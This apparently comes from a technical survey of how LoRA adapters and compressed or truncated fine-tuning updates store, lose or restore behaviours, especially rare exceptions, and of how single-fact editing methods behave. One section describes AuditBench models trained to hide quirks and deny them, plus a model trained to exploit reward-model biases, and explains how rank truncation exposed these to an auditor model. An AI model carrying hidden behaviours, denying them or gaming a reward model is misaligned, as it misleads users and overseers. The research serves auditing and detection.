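Neither the norm nor the rank of an update predicts whether it helps or harms. Altaf took Qwen3-0.6B before it was trained to follow instructions and added random updates with the same norm as the update from that training. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 59.5 percent to between 4 and 5 percent. With a random update that had the same singular values as the real one but pointed in random directions, accuracy was 5.8 percent. The real update produced a working assistant that scored 64.5 percent.

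The comparison with noise weakens the argument that LoRA must fail, but it doesn't show that the weak directions are useless. A direction can be weak because few inputs depend on it, as in the earlier example of a rule and its exception. Neither Altaf nor Dennis and colleagues tested exceptions.

### Why a low rank can fit the training data

Nguyen-Chi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape*, prove that the best solution to a fine-tuning problem can have a low rank under certain conditions. In the simplest case, fine-tuning updates one matrix and the rest of the network is frozen. If the training examples produce inputs to this matrix that span only 50 directions, the part of the update that acts on other directions can be removed without changing the training loss, so a rank of 50 is enough.

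Inputs from a large body of text can span all 4,096 directions of a wide layer, so the guarantee often allows a high rank. Nguyen-Chi and colleagues derive tighter limits for attention layers, but these also depend on the training inputs. More importantly for edge cases, two updates can produce the same outputs on every training example but different outputs for an animal that never appears in the data.

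Their result assumes a penalty on the sum of the update's singular values. For LoRA this is equivalent to weight decay, a common penalty on the squared entries of its two matrices. Such a penalty can stop the adapter from learning a rare exception even when its rank would allow it. Suppose that an exception needs a component with a singular value of 1, which adds a penalty of 0.001 and lowers the loss on that exception by 3. If the exception makes up one in 1,000 training examples, the component lowers the average loss by 0.003, which is more than the penalty. If it makes up one in 10,000, the component lowers the average loss by only 0.0003, so the loss plus penalty is lower without it.

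### How many exceptions fit in an adapter

An adapter's capacity can also be measured in bits. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, did this by training adapters on random data:

1. Draw sequences of 64 tokens at random from a list of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704 bits, and no general knowledge helps to predict it.
2. Train an adapter on a set of these sequences while the rest of the model stays frozen.
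3. Calculate how many bits it would take to write down each sequence using the adapted model's predictions. If a sequence takes 100 bits, the adapter has stored the other 604.
4. Add up the stored bits, repeat with larger sets, and take the highest total as the adapter's capacity.

As a check, Tan and colleagues also scored sequences that the adapters had never seen. The adapters appeared to have stored less than a quarter of a bit per sequence on average, so the method isn't counting general improvement as memory.

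The table shows the results for a small model with 2.2 million weights. The MLP layers, unlike the attention layers, process each token separately.

| Update | Trained numbers | Bits stored per number |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 1, all layers | 12,288 | 2.39 |
| Rank 8, attention layers | 36,864 | 2.03 |
| Rank 3, all layers | 36,864 | 2.99 |
| Rank 5, MLP layers | 38,400 | 3.06 |
| Rank 16, all layers | 196,608 | 3.40 |
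| Full fine-tuning | 2,215,488 | 3.95 |

An adapter in the MLP layers stored about 50% more information than one in the attention layers, with nearly the same number of trained parameters. In Qwen2.5-0.5B it stored more than four times as much, at 2.27 bits per parameter compared with 0.53, although Tan and colleagues caution that the attention adapters were sensitive to the learning rate. All these figures were still rising slowly when training ended, so the true capacities may be higher.

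These measurements allow a rough estimate of how many exceptions a tiny update can hold. Picking out one item from a million takes about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is slightly over a million. Thirteen 16-bit numbers contain 208 bits, so they could list at most about ten exceptions, if training used every bit perfectly. At 2.0 to 3.4 bits per number, they would hold only 26 to 44 bits, enough for one or two exceptions. Even that is a guess, because the smallest adapter Tan and colleagues tested had 12,288 numbers.

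Adapters of ordinary size can store far more. At 2 bits per number, the rank-8 adapter in the earlier example, which has 65,536 numbers, could in principle store a list of about 6,500 exceptions among a million items. That is slightly more exceptions than Allaway and colleagues generated for all their generics.

The 20 bits are for an arbitrary exception that the base model cannot predict. Real exceptions usually have something in common, and the base model often encodes them already. Training a model to apply what it already encodes about flightless birds could take much less information than listing them one by one. A company's list of fee-exempt customers is closer to the arbitrary case.

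### Answers that reinforcement learning never finds

Tan and colleagues also tested how well two training methods use an adapter's capacity. They trained the same rank-4 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B to look up details in staff records. They planted secrets in the training examples, such as a code for a particular user, which the model had to memorize because it could not read them from the question. Some secrets were random two-digit numbers and others random eight-digit numbers.

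Supervised fine-tuning stored 92 percent of the bits in the two-digit secrets and 60 percent of the bits in the eight-digit ones, while GRPO stored none. Both methods scored 100 percent on the ordinary questions, so an average score would not have shown the difference.

GRPO failed because it can reward an answer only after the model has produced it. The model never produced a correct eight-digit secret in training. It produced 1,536 answers for each two-digit secret that appeared 64 times in the data, and at most 10 of them were correct. Even the secret with 10 correct answers became only about 0.5 bits easier to predict.

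Many exceptions are easier to find than a secret code because there are only two possible answers, such as "flies" and "does not fly". If the wrong answer leads by a margin of 2.6, the right one still has a probability of about 7 percent. Over three passes of eight samples each, the model has about an 82 percent chance of producing the right answer at least once, assuming that the probability stays the same. With a margin of 6.9, the chance falls to about 2 percent. Reinforcement learning is therefore least likely to correct the exceptions on which the model is most confidently wrong.

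GRPO can still store details of particular examples when the model already often answers them correctly. On three-digit addition, the base model answered 77 percent of the questions correctly, and GRPO and supervised fine-tuning each raised this to about 94 percent. GRPO stored roughly 57 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, and supervised fine-tuning stored about 193.

These results also suggest why Morris and colleagues could succeed by training 13 parameters. GRPO takes little storage because it strengthens answers that the model can already give. Its reliance on those answers also makes it a poor method for teaching exceptions that the model would never produce.

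### Wrong labels and true exceptions

If a small update made a model less likely to fit wrong labels, developers might use it to train on messy data, but it could also stop the model from learning true exceptions. Feldman's argument about rare cases showed that a true exception that appears only once looks just like a labelling error.

Tan and colleagues' secrets are a useful test because, like random labels, they follow no rule. After supervised fine-tuning, the adapter had stored little of a secret that appeared once in the data but most of one that was repeated. It stored 4.5 of an eight-digit secret's 26.4 bits when the secret appeared once, 18.9 when it appeared 4 times, and 23.8 when it appeared 16 times.

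The single examples probably had too little influence on training to be learned fully. The adapter had enough space for them, since the 36 eight-digit secrets contain about 950 bits in total and its 2.2 million parameters could hold over 4 million bits at 2 bits each. If low influence was the cause, a developer could teach a known exception by repeating it in the data, though repeating a mislabelled example would teach the error just as well.

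Adapters easily learn consistent errors. Yang and colleagues replaced every answer in their training data with a particular wrong one, for example by turning each direction one step clockwise. The resulting adapter gave the intended wrong answer to all 128 observer questions and 197 of the 200 StepGame questions. Because these wrong labels follow a rule, the experiment doesn't show how LoRA handles scattered mistakes.

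You may not be able to tell from the update whether the labels were right. Altaf trained a model on pairs of answers with a human-style preference for one of them, then repeated the training after swapping the preferred answer in a random half of the pairs. The first model picked the preferred answer in 65 percent of new pairs and the second in 51 percent, which is about chance. Yet the two updates had the same size and nearly the same stable rank. Altaf used full fine-tuning, so the result isn't evidence about whether LoRA resists noise.

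A direct test would apply LoRA and full fine-tuning to the same data, including some isolated wrong labels and some isolated true exceptions, and count how many of each the two methods fit. If LoRA fitted fewer wrong labels but also fewer exceptions, its apparent robustness would come with worse handling of edge cases.

### What training a small update makes a model forget

The other question is whether training a small update damages what the model already knew. Tan and colleagues cite two earlier comparisons that seem to conflict on how much LoRA can learn. Biderman and colleagues found in 2024 that LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and, according to their paper's title, also forgets less. Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab reported in 2025 that LoRA matches full fine-tuning when enough layers have adapters. The capacity measurements fit both findings. A rank-16 adapter on all layers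 stored 86 percent as many bits per number as full fine-tuning, while rank-1 and attention-only adapters stored 40 to 50 percent less.

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) traced most of LoRA's forgetting to "intruder dimensions", strong new singular directions that appear in the weights after LoRA training but not after full fine-tuning. Reducing the singular values of these directions made the model better at predicting text like its pretraining data, with little loss on the new task. Over several rounds of LoRA training, models accumulated intruder dimensions and tended to perform worse.

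LoRA may also forget less because developers usually freeze the output layer. This layer holds a list of numbers, called an output embedding, for each token the model can produce. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on Korean text and measured how much worse it became at predicting English and program code. With a rank-16 adapter and a frozen output layer, the loss on English and code rose by 0.12 nats. When they also trained the output layer, the loss rose by 2.82 nats.

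The damage comes from tokens that rarely appear in the new data. At every position in the training text, training slightly lowers the score of every token except the correct next one. It raises a token's score only where that token is correct, so a token that never appears is only pushed down. These pushes are tiny, but Adam, the standard training algorithm, divides the average push on each weight by the push's typical size plus a small constant, ε. With a steady push of 0.0000001 and the usual ε of 0.00000001, the weight moves by 91 percent of a full step.

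Han and colleagues raised ε to 0.0001 for the output layer only. With this setting, the same tiny push moves a weight by 0.1 percent of a full step, while a push of 0.001 still moves it by 91 percent of a full step. Raising ε removed 91 percent of the extra forgetting in the adapter experiment. The correction has to happen during training, because none of their attempts to repair the output embeddings afterwards recovered more than 5 percent of what the model had lost.

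If a developer fine-tunes a model on texts about ducks that never mention penguins, and the output layer is free to change, each training step makes the model slightly less likely to produce the word "penguin". Han and colleagues measured average loss and didn't test exceptions such as penguins, so it is uncertain how much this would change a model's answers about them.

A frozen output layer accounts for only part of LoRA's advantage. Adapters usually train at a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, and Han and colleagues used one ten times as high. When they trained all of TinyLlama except its output layer at that rate, the loss on old material rose by 5.13 nats, compared with 0.06 for LoRA. At the lower rate, freezing the output layer removed 47 percent of the forgetting without any adapter. The output layer also matters less when the new data use familiar words. On English instructions,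 freezing it removed less than 3 percent of the forgetting in two Pythia models.

Combining a low rank with a frozen output layer doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its old abilities. Yang and colleagues froze the output layer, yet their models almost completely lost the ability to compare distances. Before training on the two direction tasks, the patched model correctly answered 94 percent of questions about which of two points on a map was closer to a third, and 92 percent of the same questions phrased in terms of the prices and weights of products. Afterward, the models with rank-1 and rank-16 adapters scored between 0 and 2 percent on both sets.

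The adapters almost always failed by treating a distance question as a StepGame problem. The rank-16 ones typically answered with a direction such as "upper-right" when the question asked for B or C. Yang and colleagues interpret this as suppression of an ability the model may still have. In the terms used for single-fact edits, the new procedure had far too wide a scope, since it overrode clear, typical questions and not just borderline cases or exceptions.

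Different training data could prevent this kind of takeover. An adapter trained only on the observer task answered every StepGame question as if it were an observer question and got 12 of 200 right in the run that Yang and colleagues report. Training on both tasks at the same rank raised the score to between 186 and 191. A developer may need to include examples of similar questions to which a new rule doesn't apply to keep the rule within its scope.

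## Experiments that shrink an update after training

Adapters trained separately at rank 4 and rank 64 differ in how their training goes as well as in size. One may suit the learning rate better or overfit sooner. A cleaner experiment is to train a single update, compress it to several sizes, and compare how the copies behave. Every copy comes from the same training run, so differences in training can't explain the results.

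A small adapter trained from scratch can draw its subject well yet match the original fine-tuned model less closely than a compressed update does. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with image generators, a 3.1 MiB adapter trained from scratch drew its subject more faithfully than a 5.5 MiB update that had been cut to a mean rank of one after training, with likeness scores of 0.668 and 0.577. But when the researchers compared images with those of the original fine-tuned model, a truncated update of 13 MiB scored 0.77, while the best trained LoRA adapter scored 0.707.

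### Retained gain and the behavioural rate

David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, applied the train-once design to LoRA adapters for language models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. They rounded each finished adapter's numbers to fewer bits and, for the smallest sizes, also removed some of its rank directions. They saved the compressed adapter to disk, loaded it back into the base model and tested the result without retraining.

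They measure what survives with the retained gain:

retained gain = (L₀ − Lᵣ) / (L₀ − L₁)

Here L₀ is the base model's loss on held-out examples, L₁ is the loss with the full adapter, and Lᵣ is the loss with the adapter compressed to r bits per value. A retained gain of 1 means that compression preserves all of the improvement from training, and 0 means that the model with the compressed adapter does no better than the base model. The retained gain can exceed 1 if compression lowers the loss further.

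The behavioural rate is the smallest r at which the retained gain is at least 90 percent. Bits per value is the size of the compressed file in bits, including everything needed to decode it, divided by the number of values in the original adapter. At 0.5 bits per value, the earlier rank-8 adapter would take up about 4 kilobytes instead of 131. A better compression method might need fewer bits, so the measured rate is an upper limit on what the behaviour requires.

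Within one dataset, more varied training material raised the rate. David and colleagues trained adapters on 2,000 to 32,000 distinct maths examples while keeping the amount of training fixed, and adapters trained on more distinct examples needed more bits. The rate also tended to rise when 8,000 examples came from a wider range of source problems. Both results are consistent with each additional kind of case taking up some space in the update. But the number of distinct examples didn't predict the rate across different kinds of data.

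### A closer copy that behaved worse

Compression methods often try to keep the compressed weights as close as possible to the originals. David and colleagues found that this can fail badly. They trained adapters on maths problems, which raised Mistral-7B's GSM8K score by 61.5 points, and then compressed the adapters in several ways. The weight error in the table is the size of the compression error relative to the size of the update.

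| Compression method | Bits per value | Weight error | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, may delete rows | 0.98 | 0.54 | 3% |
| Uniform, 1 bit | 1.02 | 0.56 | 86% |
| Adaptive, keeps every row | 1.03 | 0.56 | 86% |
| Uniform, 2 bits | 1.97 | 0.31 | 99% |
| Uniform, 4 bits | 3.39 | 0.11 | 101% |

The uniform method gives every number the same precision. The adaptive method distributes the bits to minimize the weight error. When it could also delete whole rows of the adapter's matrices (first row of the table), it reached a slightly lower error than uniform rounding but lost almost all the benefit of training, because deleting some of those rows added little to the error but greatly affected the model's answers. Without deletion, it did as well as uniform rounding.

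A standard approximation explains how a smaller error can do more harm. Let e be the list of errors in the weights, and let H be the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If the update sits at a minimum of the loss, then a small error raises the loss by about

½ eᵀHe

Suppose the update has two weights, and the loss has a curvature of 100 for the first and 1 for the second. An error of 0.1 in the first weight raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.01, or 0.5. An error of 0.5 in the second weight is five times as large but raises the loss a quarter as much, by ½ × 1 × 0.25, or 0.125.

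Weighting errors by curvature is therefore better than treating them alike, but it doesn't necessarily protect exceptions. If the second weight in the example affected only exceptions, which make up 1 percent of the inputs, its curvature of 1 in the average loss would be a curvature of 100 on the exceptions. The error that raised the average loss by 0.125 would raise the loss on exceptions by 12.5, enough for the model to give almost no probability to a right answer it had been confident in. A developer who used the average curvature to choose where to save bits would choose this weight first.

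The formula's predictions were close to the measured damage above one bit per value, but below that they were wrong in both size and sign. The failed compression in the table was at 0.98 bits, just below that limit, so the formula explains why such a reversal is possible but doesn't predict its size.

Errors of similar size also did more damage in some layers than in others. At 0.5 and 1 bit per value, David and colleagues kept more of the gain when they used the same precision in every layer than when they used fewer bits in the early, middle or late third. Using fewer bits in the last third did the most harm, although the updates were about equally large at every depth.

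### The same data in different base models

The number of bits needed to keep a behaviour depends on the base model as well as the training data. David and colleagues trained seven base models on the same three datasets. Keeping 90 percent of the gain from the maths data took 0.41 bits per value in Qwen2.5-7B but 1.03 in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a closely related model specialized in maths. Labelling items in financial reports needed the fewest bits in six of the seven models, but in Qwen2.5-7B maths needed fewer.

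A developer therefore can't assume that a compression level that worked for one model will work for another trained on the same data. There is also no reliable way to predict the rate before training. A statistic based on the corrections the base model needed to fit the data ranked datasets well within Mistral-7B (rank correlation 0.92), but not in two new models (−0.1 and −0.4).

After training, the behavioural rate can be estimated much more simply by shrinking the update. One-bit rounding distorts an update and also shrinks it along its original direction, leaving a fraction γ of its strength. Removing some of the rank directions weakens it further. David and colleagues therefore multiplied the uncompressed update by smaller and smaller factors and recorded α₉₀, the smallest factor at which it kept 90 percent of its gain. The behavioural rate was close to α₉₀/γ. For example, an update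 that keeps 90 percent of its gain down to 30 percent strength, and retains 60 percent of its strength after one-bit rounding, should need about 0.5 bits per value.

This estimate's typical error was 0.068 bits per value on 42 adapters for five base models that the researchers hadn't used to set the rule. But they had already measured these adapters' rates when they came up with the rule, so it still needs a test on new adapters.

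If compression works mostly like shrinking, it will probably lose the cases where the update's correction is small relative to the base model's preference for the wrong answer. In the earlier truncation example, the base model preferred the wrong answer on an exception by 0.6, and the update moved the margin by 1.0 towards the right one. If each logit changes in proportion to the update's strength, the model gets the exception right only above 60 percent strength, so it fails at 30 percent. For a typical case with the same starting deficit but a correction of 10, the threshold is 6 percent.

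By this argument, rarity alone doesn't make a case fragile, and an exception with a correction of 10 would be as safe as the typical case. Exceptions would be at greater risk if training tended to stop soon after the model got them right, or if a penalty on the weights kept their corrections small. David and colleagues report gains only for whole test sets, so their results can't show how often this happens.

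### Compression that repairs a damaged model

In another experiment, a model trained on corrupted data outperformed its base model after the update was compressed. David and colleagues took 32,000 maths questions and gave each one the worked solution to a different question, but kept the right final answer. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 77.6 percent on GSM8K. Training an adapter on the corrupted examples lowered the score to 23.7 percent. They then removed half of the adapter's rank directions and rounded the rest to one bit, and the model scored 82.9 percent. An adapter trained on the uncorrupted data scored 83.2 percent.

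A scaled-down update can improve a model even when the full update harms it. Suppose that scaling the update by α changes the model's performance by 2α − 5α². The full update (α = 1) then changes performance by −3, but any α between 0 and 0.4 improves on the base model, with the largest gain, 0.2, at α = 0.2. Compression that shrinks the update enough could therefore produce a model that performs better than both the base model and the fully updated one.

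To test whether shrinking was the whole explanation, the researchers compared several ways of reducing the same corrupted adapters. The table shows GSM8K scores averaged over three training runs.

| What remained of the corrupted update | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the base model) | 77.6% |
| All of it | 23.8% |
| All 16 directions, at 1 bit | 65.1% |
| The strongest direction, at 16 bits | 42.8% |
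| The strongest direction, at 1 bit | 83.2% |
| The other 15 directions, at 16 bits | 30.9% |
| A random rank-one projection, at 16 bits | 80.1% |
| All of it, scaled to the size of the strongest direction | 23.9% |

Shrinking explains much of the recovery. When the researchers kept only the strongest direction at full precision and weakened it, they recovered most of the accuracy that one-bit rounding had given. Rounding still did slightly better when the two versions had the same norm. The last row is weak evidence against shrinking if the strongest direction contained most of the update, because that version would then be hardly any smaller than the original. The random projection probably kept very little of the update, so its score may mostly reflect a return to the base model.

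David and colleagues tested every block of neighbouring directions in the update and found that the strongest did harm, a middle range helped, and the weakest had little effect. Standard truncation, which keeps the strongest directions, would therefore keep the harmful ones and remove some of the helpful ones.

Compressing a larger adapter also worked better than training a tiny one from the start. Adapters trained at rank one on the corrupted data scored about 60 percent after one-bit rounding, while adapters trained at ranks 2 to 16 and then reduced to the same final size scored 78 to 81 percent.

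This recovery doesn't mean that compression separates errors from exceptions. Every training example had the wrong worked solution, so the adapter learned a systematic fault, unlike a few mislabelled examples scattered through good data. With the compressed adapter, the smallest model tested, which has 0.5 billion weights, scored 25.0 percent. That was only 2 points above its base score, compared with 45.2 percent after clean training.

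The compressed adapters also seemed to do less damage to other abilities. On harder maths tests, the model with the clean adapter kept 44 percent of the base model's accuracy and the one with the compressed corrupted adapter kept 97 percent, though much of this gap may come from the answer format. Many of the tests were multiple-choice and allowed only 32 tokens for a letter, so a model trained to write out its solutions could reach the limit before giving one. On MATH-500, which allowed 1,024 tokens, the clean adapter lowered the score only from 58.5 to 49.5 percent.

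### Which behaviours survive a cut to rank one

AuditBench is a set of 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 unusual behaviours. Some learned their behaviour from documents that described it, and others from conversations that demonstrated it. All of them were then trained to deny having it. The behaviours and the denials are both in LoRA adapters, so researchers can lower the adapters' rank and see what this removes.

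Researchers kept only the strongest direction of every matrix in these adapters. A language model acting as an auditor then read some of each truncated model's answers and made ten guesses about its unusual behaviour. Another model judged whether any guess was right. The auditor succeeded with 85 to 98 percent of the document-trained models but only 18 to 38 percent of the transcript-trained ones.

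Overt behaviours, such as deferring to users or trying to form an emotional bond with them, were among the easiest for the auditor to identify after truncation. It did poorly on behaviours that depend on context, which are the closest to exceptions because the model has to learn when they apply as well as what to do.

However, the score measures whether the auditor identified a behaviour, not how faithfully the truncated model preserved it. A model that showed the behaviour in the wrong situations could still count as a success. One model had learned to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, and to behave normally with everyone else. After truncation, it described a tendency to agree too readily with people who had certain professional affiliations or credentials. An auditor could recognize the trained behaviour from this description, even though it is much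 broader than the original condition.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a model may keep a behaviour that it can't describe. Even before they were trained to deny their behaviour, the document-trained models admitted it 59 percent of the time and the transcript-trained models only 10.5 percent, so truncation may not explain all of the difference between the two groups. The transcript-trained models' updates also tended to have higher stable ranks, so cutting them to rank one probably removed a larger share of each update.

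One proposed explanation for the successes is that the strongest direction contained the unusual behaviour and weaker ones contained the denial. If so, truncation exposed the more general behaviour by removing the denial that overrode it, much as it might remove the exception for penguins from the rule that birds fly. The experiment didn't test this directly, and training doesn't guarantee that two behaviours will occupy separate directions.

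The result was very different for a model trained to exploit 52 biases in a reward model, a system that scores answers during training. One bias was a preference for numbers with a decimal place, even where it made no sense. The auditor had ten guesses at each rank. It identified none of the biases at rank one, and three at each of ranks two and three. This update had higher stable ranks than those in AuditBench. A cut that leaves one dominant behaviour recognizable can therefore remove nearly every sign of a large collection of narrow ones. The case with many narrow behaviours is closer to the problem of preserving many exceptions.

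### Keeping a component or removing it

In *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, Liao, Bao and Cao (2026) tested whether part of an update can have an effect even if removing it barely changes a model's accuracy. They used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and fine-tuned the last six blocks of its visual network to classify pictures. For each type of weight, they then made one copy of the model with only that type's changes reversed and another with only that type's changes kept.

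The table shows the results for the attention layers' value and output weights, which determine what information those layers pass on. The margin in this study is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes.

| Task | Base accuracy | Fine-tuned accuracy | Points lost by reversing the changes | Margin lost by reversing them | Share of gain from these changes alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
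| Financial charts | 13.6% | 98.5% | 0.0 | 1.5 | 81% |
| Flowers | 78.7% | 99.0% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 55% |
| Satellite images | 47.0% | 97.7% | 1.0 | 2.9 | 87% |
| Aircraft | 31.1% | 74.3% | 6.1 | 1.0 | 43% |
| Flowers, smaller model | 69.7% | 97.4% | 3.0 | 1.4 | 44% |

On the charts, reversing these changes did not reduce accuracy, but keeping only these changes preserved 81 percent of the improvement. Other parts of the update could produce many of the same right answers, so removing one part made little difference. The choice of weights still mattered, because keeping a random selection of changes of the same size recovered less of the improvement in loss on every task.

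Margins are more informative than accuracy about borderline cases, because they can shrink a lot while accuracy barely changes. The average margin on charts fell from 7.6 to 6.1 while accuracy stayed at 98.5 percent. When Liao and colleagues reversed the changes in the MLP layers, the average margin fell by 5.1 but accuracy fell by only 1.4 points. A model like this might do almost as well on the test and then get many more answers wrong after a second edit, such as rounding to 4 bits. The average doesn't show how many charts had become near-ties.

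The copies that kept only the value and output changes recovered 43 to 87 percent of the accuracy gain but just 23 to 28 percent of the margin gain. They also differed from the fully fine-tuned model on individual pictures, agreeing with it on only 55 percent of them in the aircraft task. A developer who kept the part of an update with the best accuracy for its size could end up with a model that is often right by a narrow margin, and on different cases from the fully fine-tuned model.

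### Reversing the weak part of an update

Compressing an update can also bring back abilities that the training damaged. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) fully fine-tuned two language models on seven tasks each, then removed the weak directions from the finished updates. They assumed that the strong directions contained what the model had learned from the task and that the weak ones were mostly noise from training. For a square matrix, their method keeps only the directions whose singular values exceed about 2.86 times the median. In one matrix, it kept 30 of 3,072 directions.

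They tested each model on nine benchmarks unrelated to its training task, which gave 126 comparisons with the base models. Fine-tuning had lowered 30 of these scores by at least 3 points and raised 55. On average, removing the weak directions reversed 80.9 percent of the losses and kept 73.1 percent of the gains. The models also kept 97.3 percent of their accuracy on their training tasks.

A single average over the benchmarks would have hidden some of the worst damage. One Qwen model's score on GSM8K fell from 93.0 to 1.1 percent after the model was trained on medical questions. The repair recovered 87.6 percent of that loss, bringing the score to about 82 percent.

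Small improvements may also be easier to lose. The repaired models kept about 80 percent of gains between 20 and 40 points but only 66 percent of gains between 3 and 10 points. Measurement noise could explain part of this difference, because it affects small gains more. But the same difference would appear if some small gains depended on weak directions, which Abro and Tahir acknowledge their method removes regardless of what they contain.

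The removed singular values closely resembled those of random noise, but weak directions like these can still contain corrections that only a few inputs need.

One of their safety tests, XSTest, does measure exceptions. It includes 250 harmless requests that look dangerous, which are exceptions to a rule of refusing requests that sound harmful. One Qwen base model failed to comply fully with 7 of them. That number rose to 39 after fine-tuning on a question-answering task and fell to 10 after the repair. This is encouraging evidence that reversing the weak part of an update can restore exceptions the base model already handled. It is not evidence about exceptions the update was meant to teach, because reversing the entire update would restore the old ones even better.

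Changing the strengths of the directions without removing any can also have large effects. In *Spectral Surgery*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept every direction of a finished LoRA adapter and adjusted about 1,000 singular values. They used 128 examples to estimate how each singular value affected the loss, then strengthened some and weakened others while keeping their sum the same. One version of the method raised a Llama model's score on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, from 74.0 to 78.4 percent.

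The same version lowered a Qwen model's score for following instructions from 59.0 to 17.3 percent, while random adjustments gave 59.7 percent. The test counts an answer as correct only if it obeys every instruction in the prompt, so missing one small requirement is enough to fail. Tian and colleagues suggest that their method favoured directions that lowered the loss on the 128 examples at the expense of such strict requirements. Any method that chooses what to keep from a small sample of typical inputs could harm exceptions in the same way.

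### A test for exceptions

Averages like the ones in these experiments can stay high even if compressing an update removes every exception the model learned from it. Suppose a rule covers 98 percent of a test and exceptions make up the other 2 percent. Training raises accuracy from 40 to 90 percent on the rule and from 0 to 90 percent on the exceptions. If compression then loses all the exceptions and nothing else, overall accuracy falls only from 90 to 88.2 percent. The compressed update keeps 96.5 percent of the accuracy gain, which is above the 90 percent threshold.

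None of the experiments separates the exceptions that an update taught from the rest of what it taught. The following comparison would:

1. Train one update on a rule and a set of labelled exceptions that the base model gets wrong. Repeat the training several times, with the exceptions making up different shares of the data.
2. Before compressing anything, choose test questions that the base model gets wrong and the full update gets right. Pair each exception with a typical case that had a similar margin both before and after training.
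3. Compress each update to several sizes by rounding it, by truncating its rank, and by simply scaling it down.
4. At each size, record what share of the exceptions and what share of the paired typical cases the model still gets right. Find the smallest size that keeps 90 percent of each.

The pairing is needed to distinguish two explanations. If exceptions and their typical partners fail at the same sizes, narrow margins explain the losses, and a developer could protect exceptions by training until their margins are wider. If exceptions fail sooner than their partners under truncation but not under scaling, they probably depend on weaker directions, and the developer needs a compression method that keeps those directions.

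The test would need a few hundred exceptions. With 400 independent ones, a measured retention of 90 percent would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. Like other edge sets, the test set should also include cases that fall just outside an exception and borderline cases that the full update gets wrong.

Experiments that shrink an update after training should report old exceptions, which the base model already got right, separately from new ones learned from the update. As the update shrinks towards zero, the model returns to its base version, recovering all the old exceptions and losing all the new ones. These changes could cancel out in a combined score, leaving it level throughout.

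## Experiments that edit a single fact

An edit to a single fact should change one answer, along with any others that follow from it, and leave the rest unchanged. Researchers often test such edits with false facts, so that the model can't already know the new answer. In one standard example, the edit changes the model's answer about the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, a French actress, from French to English.

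### How locate-then-edit works

The most common methods refine the rank-one rewrite from the robin example and apply it to one or a few of the model's matrices. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, describe the procedure they share, known as locate-then-edit:

1. Find the place to edit. A search called causal tracing looks for the token and the layer where a change to the model's internal vector does most to steer the answer. The token is usually the last one in the subject's name, here "Darrieux".
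2. Record the key k, the vector that enters the chosen matrix W at that token.
3. Use gradient descent to find an output vector m that would make the model continue "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English".
4. Solve for an update ΔW that sends k to m but barely changes the outputs for a sample of other keys, taken from text such as Wikipedia.

For one fact, the last step makes this sum as small as possible:

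‖(W + ΔW)k − m‖ + λ × Σ ‖ΔW kⱼ‖

The first term is the error on the new fact. The second is the sum of the changes to the sampled keys kⱼ, weighted by λ. ROME, an early method, makes a rank-one update to a single layer. MEMIT spreads many edits over several layers, and AlphaEdit allows only updates that have no effect on the sampled keys.

Protecting the sampled keys can shift the damage elsewhere. Suppose k is (1, 0) and the only sampled key is (0.6, 0.8). The simplest rank-one update applies the full correction to k but also 0.6 of it to the sampled key. An update that acts along (1, −0.75) still applies the full correction to k and none to the sampled key. But for (0.6, −0.8), which wasn't in the sample, the unwanted change rises from 0.6 of the correction to 1.2. Real layers have thousands of directions, so an update can spread its side effects much more thinly.

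### Reliability, generality and locality

Researchers usually judge an edit by three scores. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing*, define them as follows:

- Reliability is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer to the original request.
- Generality is the share of equivalent requests, such as rewordings, that get the new answer.
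- Locality measures how little the edit changes the model's answers to unrelated inputs. For each input, it takes the KL divergence between the model's predictions after and before the edit and computes e to the power of minus that number. The average over inputs is 1 if nothing has changed.

Other papers use the names efficacy, generalization and specificity, and often measure locality by counting unchanged answers. Researchers measure generality on inputs inside an edit's scope and locality on inputs outside it. How well these measures test the boundary depends on which inputs the researchers choose.

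### "Is" and "is not"

A model edited to give English as Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue shouldn't complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". Liu and colleagues tested this with nine locate-then-edit methods, four datasets and two chat models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They made 2,000 edits per dataset, in batches of 100. They also ran the reverse test, editing the model to complete the "is not" prompt with "English" and then giving it the "is" prompt.

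The table shows how often Llama gave the edit's target word, such as "English". Each cell gives the lowest and highest score among the nine methods. The second and fourth columns of scores should be low.

| Dataset | Edit "is", ask "is" | Edit "is", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 96–98% | 67–77% | 96–98% | 76–86% |
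| ZsRE | 94–96% | 83–89% | 94–96% | 82–92% |
| MQuAKE | 78–97% | 52–65% | 77–96% | 67–82% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 65–78% | 4–8% | 59–74% | 34–56% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets. The Wiki-CounterFact results don't fit that conclusion. After a positive edit, Llama rarely answered a negated prompt with the target word, and Qwen did so in 2 to 15 percent of cases. Even on Multi-CounterFact, adding "not" lowered Llama's score by 20 to 31 points, so the negation had some effect.

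Their explanation is that the edit creates a shortcut from the subject to the answer. They compare it to an adversarial attack, in which a little meaningless noise makes an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Both methods search for the smallest change that produces a chosen output. The editing objective rewards the model for producing "English" after one prompt but doesn't specify when "English" would be wrong.

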